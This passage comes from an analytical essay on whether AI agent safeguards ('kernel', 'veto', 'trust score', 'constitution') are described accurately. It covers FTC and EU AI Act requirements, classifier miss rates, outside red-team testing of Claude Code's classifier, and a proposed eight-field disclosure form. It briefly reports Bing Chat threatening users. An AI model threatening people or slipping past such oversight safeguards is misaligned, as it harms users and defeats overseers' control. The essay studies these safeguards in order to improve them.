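The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports two other defences. Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and implicitly approved them by doing nothing. It also argued that the accusations violated its right to free speech. US constitutional law doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so the free-speech argument depends on whether the names were misleading.

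The case is a limited precedent for software. The DMV's accusations cited both the name and a sentence saying that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV could also threaten Tesla's licences, but developers don't need a licence to publish a Python package.

### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, the FTC began demanding evidence about safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) first reported the demands on October 15 in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguarding practices. These details came from one unnamed person, but CBS News also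 reported the subpoenas in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On October 26, the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

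As of the latest reports, the FTC is still gathering evidence, and a demand for documents or testimony is not an accusation. The agency asked for marketing materials and records of safeguards, which would let it compare what the companies promised with what they did, as it did with Zoom. The reports don't identify any claim that the agency considers deceptive.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Section 5 mostly regulates what sellers choose to claim. A seller who publishes no miss rate generally has no duty to measure one, unless leaving it out makes another claim misleading. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure, to supply certain information.

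The word "governed" on a dashboard would not meet the requirements of Article 13 or Article 15 for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires a system to come with concise, complete, correct and clear instructions that cover its purpose, its limits, the circumstances that may affect its performance, and the measures for human oversight. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.

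Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. Some oversight measures can be built into the product, and others are left to the organisation that uses it.

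As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these articles from August 2, 2026 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and a year later to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Anyone who relies on a date should check the current text of the Act, and a vendor that advertises compliance should state which timetable it assumes.

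Writing code does not by itself make most coding agents high-risk systems. A policy engine that only applies rules written by people may not count as an AI system under the Act. The duties fall mainly on the provider of the complete high-risk system. The Act exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components from having to give that provider technical information under a written agreement.

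### Two tools measured against Article 14

AEGIS and Microsoft's toolkit both claim to map to Article 14. A mapping can be useful if it shows a developer which feature might help with which requirement. It doesn't establish that a system using the feature meets the requirement, as a comparison with the documented mechanisms shows.

| What the overseer must be able to do | AEGIS | Agent Governance Toolkit |
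|---|---|---|
| Understand abilities and limits | Prints a confidence figure without explaining it | Lists its limitations, but the dashboard can show "governed" with no rules loaded |
| Disregard or override the output | Can return "escalate to human", which the calling program may ignore | Offers approval workflows, but the announcement doesn't specify who approves |
| Stop the system safely | Has a HALT verdict, which the calling program may ignore | Has a kill switch that depends on a termination function from the developer |

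Both tools therefore supply parts of an oversight system. A developer using AEGIS would have to make the agent wait for a person after every escalation, and one using Microsoft's toolkit would have to write and test the termination function. A function that only ends the program might not be safe, because stopping an agent halfway through a database change may leave the data in a bad state.

Neither tool can ensure that the person approving actions pays attention, so an organisation could install an approval step and still lack effective oversight, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands suggests. "Provides an approval step that can support Article 14" would accurately describe such a feature, but calling it "Article 14 compliant" would require evidence about the whole system and the people who run it.

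### Business buyers and "as is" licences

Free software commonly comes with a licence that provides it "as is" and disclaims all warranties. The licence limits what users can demand from the publisher if the software fails, but the FTC is not a party to it. The FTC warns that pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message, and few people who read a false claim of "zero policy violations" on the front page would take standard licence text as a correction.

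The licence matters more when a user wants compensation. Ferguson explains that a buyer who entered a contract because of a material misrepresentation can cancel it and seek to recover what they paid. That helps a company with an expensive subscription, but a developer who paid nothing for a tool has no payment to recover. The developer's serious loss is more likely to be a deleted database, and the "as is" terms may well block a claim for that, depending on the country and the facts.

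Large companies can protect themselves by asking for a trial, writing a specific guarantee into the contract and having their own engineers test the safeguard. So a regulator with few staff has less reason to help them than to help a small firm that has only the vendor's website to rely on.

### Enforcement and the risk to open publication

The case for enforcing the existing rules starts with the fact that safeguards are hard to check. In its comment on the Workado settlement, the privacy group EPIC argued that average consumers cannot investigate an AI company's claims or test their accuracy. It wanted the FTC to make Workado submit its claims to an independent auditor. Developers can test more than most consumers, but few will collect hundreds of dangerous tool calls to test a free package before installing it.

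Deception also harms honest competitors, as Chopra argued in the Zoom case. A company that publishes a 17% miss rate may look worse than one that promises "enforcement" and publishes nothing. If regulators ignore the second company, the first has a reason to stop publishing its miss rate.

The opposing worry is that legal risk would discourage people from sharing safety tools. A large company can pay for lawyers and tests, but a volunteer may take the project down. It's also hard to know how much testing would be enough. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing. Publishers might also fear that the FTC would use their own reports of failures against them.

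The Workado case suggests that publishing an unflattering measurement is safer than advertising a better one from the wrong test, though it is only one case. The Norwegian students had published a model with a serious weakness, along with the figures that revealed it. In its complaint, the FTC used those figures against Workado, which had ignored them, and brought no charge against the students.

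Publishers can also reduce the evidence they need by claiming less. A few software tests are enough to support "refuses any call that matches a deny rule", but a publisher who claims the tool "prevents dangerous actions" needs a measured miss rate. Suggestive names are a bigger problem, because the FTC expects sellers to have evidence for every reasonable interpretation of what they imply, and a volunteer who names a module "Veto" may not foresee them all. But changing the name or adding a sentence to clarify it takes minutes, whereas measuring how many dangerous calls the module misses could take weeks.

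## Standards for stating what a safeguard does

A developer who suspects that the name "Veto" overstates what a module does can rename the module, or keep the name and state beside it what the module does. A new name can remove a false association, but it is too short to include facts such as a miss rate, which a statement can supply.

### Wishful names

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes that it understands, which still has to be shown. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and expected them to mislead the programmer most of all. His remedy, quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), was to rename the loop G0034 and then try to convince someone that G0034 implements some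 part of understanding.

One of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved puzzles. "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have caused less excitement.

The same test works on governance labels. If a developer replaces "Safety Council" with "G0034" throughout the documentation and a reader can still tell what the module stops, the old name probably did little harm. If the reader can't tell, the documentation was using the name in place of an explanation. Under this test, the Consensus Builder script would print "G0034 reached and validated", and the user would learn nothing from it.

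*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* applies the warning to the names of tests. Researchers named one dataset "reading comprehension", and when models beat people on it, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The test covered only a narrow version of that skill, and models could score well by using statistical shortcuts. Names can mislead in the same way when the test is of a safeguard. If a "safety benchmark" consists of 100 attempts to delete files, it measures how well a check catches such attempts, but a maker who quotes the score under the benchmark's name implies much broader protection.

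Meaningless names have drawbacks too. An operator who needs to stop an agent in a hurry will find a button marked "kill switch" sooner than one marked G0034. McDermott was writing about researchers who fooled themselves, and names that help prevent that can still be bad labels for a control panel.

### The vocabulary audit

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) contains the most detailed recent plan for replacing words. Lasser-Chere is a developmental psychologist, and the other two work at the data company Redpanda. They argue that words like memory, values and trust bring assumptions about people into the rules for AI agents. People treat someone's years of reliability as evidence of a character that will persist in new situations. The three authors argue that an agent's record shows only how it behaves under conditions like those it has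 already met.

Their taxonomy has 37 terms, of which 23 are borrowed words and 14 are replacements. An agent's "memory" becomes "retrieved context", its "decision" becomes "output selection", and "trustworthiness" becomes "performance-based reliability". To find the borrowed words, an organisation asks six questions about any document that describes or governs an agent:

1. Does it describe the agent as learning from experience, remembering, or having a track record that earns it more trust?
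2. Does it explain the agent's behaviour by attention, intent or values?
3. Does it treat a more capable model as a more trustworthy one?
4. Does it expect the agent to hesitate or use discretion when instructions conflict?
5. Does it give the agent more freedom because it has behaved consistently?
6. Does it hold the agent accountable, or fail to name a person who is accountable for each output?

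If the answer to any question is "yes", the document needs new wording. For Microsoft's trust score, the answers to the first and fifth questions are "yes", and the audit has found a real problem. An agent can build up a score of 800 by reading files and then qualify to deploy software, which it has never done. Lasser-Chere and colleagues would limit an agent's permissions to the conditions in which it has already performed well. The answer to the sixth question is "yes" for the toolkit's sponsor field, which accepts any text with an @ sign.

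Renaming the score would not fix either problem. If Microsoft called it "performance-based reliability" and kept the formula, the same agent would get the same permissions, and the new name might mislead more because it suggests that somebody has measured reliability. Lasser-Chere and colleagues warn that new words will lead to the same errors if the assumptions stay the same, and that an organisation could adopt the vocabulary without building any of the controls it implies.

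The audit also helps less with the other governance labels, because it checks for psychological language. The terms printed in the paper include "trust" but not "board", "council", "veto" or "democratic". For a sentence like "The council can veto any deployment", the sixth question would be useful because it covers whether there is an accountable person, but none of the six covers whether a veto actually stops a deployment.

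Lasser-Chere and colleagues describe their work as a conceptual analysis, not an empirical study. They open with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 produced messages professing love for a journalist and threatening users. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could leave the model "confused" and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that this word led the company to respond as if it were managing a confused person. They concede that Microsoft might have made the same change if it had used other words, and that a limit on length is defensible whichever words are used.

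The paper also doesn't report a trial in which two people audited the same document to see whether they flagged the same sentences. Some of its findings look like false alarms. For example, it objects to the EU AI Act's requirement that systems "perform consistently" because it considers consistency a character trait, but engineers also require pumps to perform consistently. Some of the words can't be replaced everywhere. "Automated decision-making" is a legal term in EU data protection law, so the paper advises companies to use the new vocabulary internally and keep a list that maps it to the legal one.

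### Reasons to keep familiar words

Microsoft borrowed patterns from operating systems and reliability engineering. Operating systems had already solved the problem of untrusted programs sharing a machine, and reliability engineers had worked out how to stop one failure from spreading. Siddique writes that adapting these patterns to agents was more effective than inventing new ones.

Strictly, this is an argument for reusing designs, but the names that come with them can also be useful. The toolkit's "circuit breakers" are a good example. An electrical breaker cuts the current when it exceeds a limit, and a software breaker stops requests to a service that keeps failing. An engineer who knows the word can ask what trips the breaker and who resets it. The name fits because the software copies a breaker's defining feature. "Kernel" fits less well because the toolkit left out the separation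 that protects a real kernel from the programs it controls.

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) also accept that metaphors can be productive. Computer scientists took "reward" from behaviourist psychology, and the algorithms they built later helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine neurons do. The experts who used the word shared an understanding of its limits, but AI terms now spread quickly to journalists, investors and officials who don't share that understanding.

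They call the resulting problem "glosslighting": using a word for its familiar associations while keeping a narrow technical definition to retreat to. It does not require an intention to deceive. For example, a well-known paper on prompting leaves open whether a neural network is actually "reasoning", but its title includes the phrase "Elicits Reasoning". Using "kernel" in a launch post and "Python middleware" in the README fits the same pattern, whatever Siddique intended.

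LaCroix and colleagues conclude that scare quotes, caveats and footnotes do not remove the risk, so people who introduce such terms should choose plainer ones. They did not test this claim. The experiments on reliance suggest that a specific caveat can help if people see it as they decide. The objection is therefore stronger against a disclaimer in another document than against a specific caveat next to the name.

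In June 2026 the British digital agency dxw had a similar argument about the word "guardrail", and published both sides in *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* Opponents of the word pointed out that a motorway guardrail is a solid, fairly predictable barrier and people can usually see where it failed, while an AI guardrail may be only a polite request in a prompt, with an unclear chance of failure. Defenders replied that people can climb over balcony rails, that motorway barriers corrode, and that the word is too common to change. dxw decided to be open about the risks whichever word it used.

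Metal guardrails do fail, as the defenders say, but they are rated for specific impacts. Under the European standard EN 1317, a class N2 road barrier has to contain a 1,500 kg car that hits it at 110 km/h and an angle of 20 degrees. The rating doesn't cover lorries, which may go through the barrier. AI guardrails seldom have a comparable rating, and dxw's call for openness doesn't specify what a maker should disclose.

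### Anthropic's choice of "constitution"

Anthropic has explained its choice of a governance word more fully than most companies have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that no existing term was perfect for a document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic chose "constitution" because a constitution creates something, often gives it a purpose, and sets out its relationships to others. The document also has "final constitutional authority", so it overrides any conflicting instruction or guideline.

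Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses the word "constitution" in an older sense, in which a person's constitution is their basic nature. It disclaims the common meaning of a rigid legal text applied mechanically, and adds that legal constitutions aren't necessarily like that either. It compares the document to a trellis, which supports a plant as it grows, rather than a cage.

Lawfare, a publication on law and security, finds similarities between Anthropic's constitution and a traditional one. The document sets out broad values without dictating every action, its values override other rules, and it can change when circumstances require. But citizens can often go to court to make a government obey its constitution. Anthropic writes, interprets and revises its own, and no equivalent court exists to enforce it.

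"Final authority" settles which text prevails when two texts conflict. It is easy to misread as a guarantee of what the model will do, but Anthropic trains its models on the constitution, and training is imperfect. Askell and colleagues write on the second page that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. In the announcement *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic also asks readers to keep the "gap between intention and reality" in mind, and promises to report departures in the documents that accompany each model.

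That makes the word easier to defend than "kernel", because the most important limit appears in the announcement and near the beginning of the document. But the explanation of the word is on page 81 of 84, after most readers will have settled on a meaning.

### How other fields fixed their terms

Engineers in other fields have had the same trouble with words. RFC 2119 (1997), by Scott Bradner, gives fixed meanings to a few words used in the documents that define internet protocols. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that implementers may ignore the instruction if they have a good reason in particular circumstances and have weighed the consequences. MAY marks a free choice. An update, RFC 8174, limited these meanings to words in capitals, so "should" in lowercase keeps its ordinary sense.

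Using this vocabulary in the documentation of safeguards would show which measures are required and which are only recommended. Microsoft's identity specification only recommends verifying an agent's human sponsor, which makes verification a SHOULD, so a product could skip it and still follow the specification.

Nobody certifies that a product obeys the MUSTs in a standard. Reviewers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the standards, check how a document uses the words. After that, much of the pressure to comply comes from the fact that a program that breaks a protocol often can't communicate with others. Safeguards lack this pressure because when a policy engine fails to block a dangerous call, no error message appears, and the agent may even finish sooner.

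SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. It advises against popular terms such as "autonomous", "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic" because people use them inconsistently. "Autonomous" can also hide a vehicle's dependence on outside communication. Under J3016, a manufacturer should instead state the level and the "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the system is designed. For example, a level 4 taxi might be designed to operate without a driver in only one city.

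SAE doesn't check any of this, and manufacturers assign the levels to their own systems. Tesla sold "Full Self-Driving" for years despite SAE's advice against such terms, and the California DMV acted against the name under state law. A list of discouraged words evidently has little effect unless a regulator or large buyers back it. The operational design domain is the more useful idea for agent safeguards because it ties a claim to stated conditions.

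The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, adds an outside examiner. The vendor first writes a "security target", which identifies the exact version of the product, the threats it addresses, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security functions the vendor claims for it. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a national body certifies the result. The product gets an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which describes how thorough the examination was, not how secure the product is.

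An evaluated claim can mislead buyers in the same way as an unevaluated one if its rating is quoted without its conditions. In 2002, Windows 2000 received a certificate at level 4 (EAL4) against a set of requirements that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". The claim did not cover determined attackers. The security documents stated this openly, but a buyer who saw only "EAL4" would not have known.

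An assurance case breaks a claim into smaller claims and attaches an argument and evidence to each. For example, "No deployment runs until a reviewer has approved it" requires that every deployment passes through the check, that the check refuses any deployment without an approval, and that only a reviewer can record an approval. A developer could support the first claim by trying to deploy by other routes, the second by testing the check, and the third by inspecting who has permission to write the approval record. AEGIS's rule check could satisfy the second claim but fail the third, because it accepts whatever approval the calling program reports.

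In some industries a regulator reads the safety case, but in software usually nobody outside the company has to. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required the operators of offshore installations to submit safety cases, which the Health and Safety Executive has to accept before an installation can operate.

### What, precisely, is being assured

Amer and colleagues, who proved the limits on exact output guards, ask three questions of anyone who proposes an AI system or a restriction on one. The first is "What, precisely, is being assured?" The answer should specify the rules and circumstances covered, give the reasons for them, and say which claims have been proved, which have been measured, and which are only expected.

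They also list what a defensible assurance contains: the policy, the outputs or actions it covers, the assumptions about what the safeguard can observe and stop, and the evidence for anything beyond a formal guarantee. The assurance should also describe known exclusions and name who can respond to challenges. "Usually works" is a claim to test, and anyone who makes it still has to specify what works and under which conditions.

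When no guard can enforce a rule exactly, Amer and colleagues recommend writing down a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of attacker. For instance, a company might replace "never outputs destructive code" with "lets through at most 2% of the destructive programs in test set T, if an attacker gets ten attempts at each". A tester can check the second version, although it sounds worse.

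Their second question is what harm the restriction might do. A filter on a security tool could block the unfamiliar technique that would have revealed a weakness. Blocking more is therefore not automatically safer, and a miss rate means little without the rate of wrongful blocks. The third question is who can challenge and repair the system. Amer and colleagues want those people to have enough information, time and authority to refuse or suspend it, and they do not accept a human approval step as oversight by itself. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Claude Code had the authority to refuse them, but they probably lacked attention, which an organisation cannot supply by assigning roles.

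Amer and colleagues offer questions but no standard form for the answers. Alglave's ten "trust pillars" come closer to one. For example, "delegation limits" means an agent's powers must not widen silently, and "survivability" means the system must fall back safely to manual handling when it fails.

A company could state what its classifier covers and how often it misses without publishing the classifier. This should address the objection, which some makers will raise, that precise statements reveal trade secrets. Alglave, who works at the chip designer Arm, points out that Arm publishes a "behavioural envelope" for its processors, which describes what they may do without revealing how they do it.

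### A guarantee statement in eight fields

The form below combines ideas from these sources, none of which proposes it in this exact form. The covered event and the exclusions come from security targets and from Amer and colleagues' first question. The location matters because a safeguard can enforce a rule only where it can detect and stop the action. The override field follows from the meaning of a veto. The type of evidence is proved, measured or untested, and a miss rate must be reported with its test set. The date, with the version if possible, shows how old the evidence is.

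The table applies the form to AEGIS's boardroom, Microsoft's policy engine with the "deny overrides" strategy, and Microsoft's trust score. "Unknown" means the answer isn't clear from the makers' documentation, as described above.

| Field | "Board" (AEGIS) | "Veto" (policy engine) | "Trust score" (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event covered | A question or code change that someone submits | A tool call that passes through the engine | A request for a permission that depends on the score |
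| Mechanism | 17 prompted agents debate, and the CEO agent decides | Any matching deny rule refuses the call | A weighted average of five ratings, compared with a threshold |
| Where it runs | In a Python package that returns a decision to the calling program | In the same process as the agents | In application code |
| Who can override it | The calling program | Anyone who can change the rules or the strategy | The developer who sets the thresholds |
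| Type of evidence | Software tests; quality of decisions untested | Software tests; share of dangerous calls stopped untested | Untested as a prediction of behaviour |
| Miss rate and test set | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Excluded | Actions that nobody submits | Calls by other routes, dangerous calls that no rule forbids, harmful series of permitted calls | Misconduct that past behaviour gave no sign of |
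| Date of the evidence | Unknown | April and May 2026 | 2026 draft specification |

None of the three safeguards comes with a miss rate. At launch, Microsoft reported more than 9,500 software tests and gave the engine's speed to a fraction of a millisecond, but it did not report what share of dangerous calls the engine stops. That share depends on the rules each customer writes, so Microsoft could publish a figure only for a sample set of rules.

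Makers can fill in the field. For example, an entry for March 2026 based on Anthropic's figures for Claude Code's classifier would read: "Missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from employees' real sessions (95% range 9–30%); wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions."

Most people won't need eight fields every time they see the name. A short version can stand directly beside it:

- Board: "Advisory. One model plays 17 roles by default. Quality of decisions untested."
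- Veto: "Stops every call that reaches it and matches a deny rule. Miss rate unknown."
- Trust score: "Summarises past behaviour. Untested as a prediction."

These lines also help to decide between the two remedies. If the line adds to the name, the name can stay. "Veto" can stay, since the engine does stop the call. "Board" can stay if it becomes "advisory board", because people already know that an advisory board doesn't run the company. If the line contradicts the name, the maker should change the name, because readers would otherwise have to believe one and ignore the other. For example, "runs in the same process as the programs it controls" contradicts "kernel", and "untested as a prediction" contradicts the "trusted" tier, which could be called "tier 4" instead.

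### Unread, outdated and false statements

Long disclosures often go unread. Many developers don't even read permission requests carefully, and those are much shorter than an eight-row table. The short line is for these developers. The full table is for the people who choose a safeguard for a whole company, and they read it once. If makers also published the fields in a fixed format, a company could have its installer reject any safeguard with an unknown miss rate.

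A neat table might also backfire by making people feel informed, as the words "formally verified" did in the FinBot experiment. Although this form should help, nobody has tested it on developers. The experiment proposed earlier would test the form's most important part, the figure beside the safeguard's name.

Figures also go out of date. Microsoft's toolkit and Anthropic's classifier both changed within months of launch. A date shows readers how old a figure is but doesn't update it. The maker could rerun the test for every release, as many projects already do with software tests, and set the field back to "unknown" if the test doesn't run. The problem is more awkward under the Common Criteria, where a certificate covers one version of a product, so a buyer may have to choose between the version the laboratory examined and a newer one with security fixes.

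When testers reuse a test, developers gradually tune their safeguard to pass it. Testers can keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, but then scores from different years aren't comparable. Reporting scores on both a fixed public set and a fresh hidden one would solve most of this, but it would take more work. A growing gap between the two scores would suggest that developers had tuned the safeguard to the public cases.

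The most serious objection is that a maker can fill in the form falsely. A precise false claim is at least easier to expose than a vague one, because a single matching call that runs disproves "stops every call that matches a deny rule". A regulator enforcing the rules on deceptive claims can also compare a precise claim with the facts.

Outside testers can also check what a safeguard does. Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's classifier with Anthropic's cooperation. Yang and colleagues tested it with their own tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had published. Readers can work out why the rates differ only because Yang's group described its test set, so an outside figure needs the same supporting details as the maker's own.

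An evaluator can be independent in name only, as the allegations about Evolv's test suggest. Vendors usually choose and pay the laboratory that evaluates their product under the Common Criteria. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, also had a safety case, and an independent adviser had signed off the work. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

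An outside test is therefore most useful when the tester chooses the cases, discloses who paid, and publishes both what the safeguard failed to block and what it blocked wrongly, without edits by the maker. A company that sells a safeguard for customer databases can afford such a test. A volunteer usually can't, but can publish a test script that anyone can run, which may be enough for simple claims.
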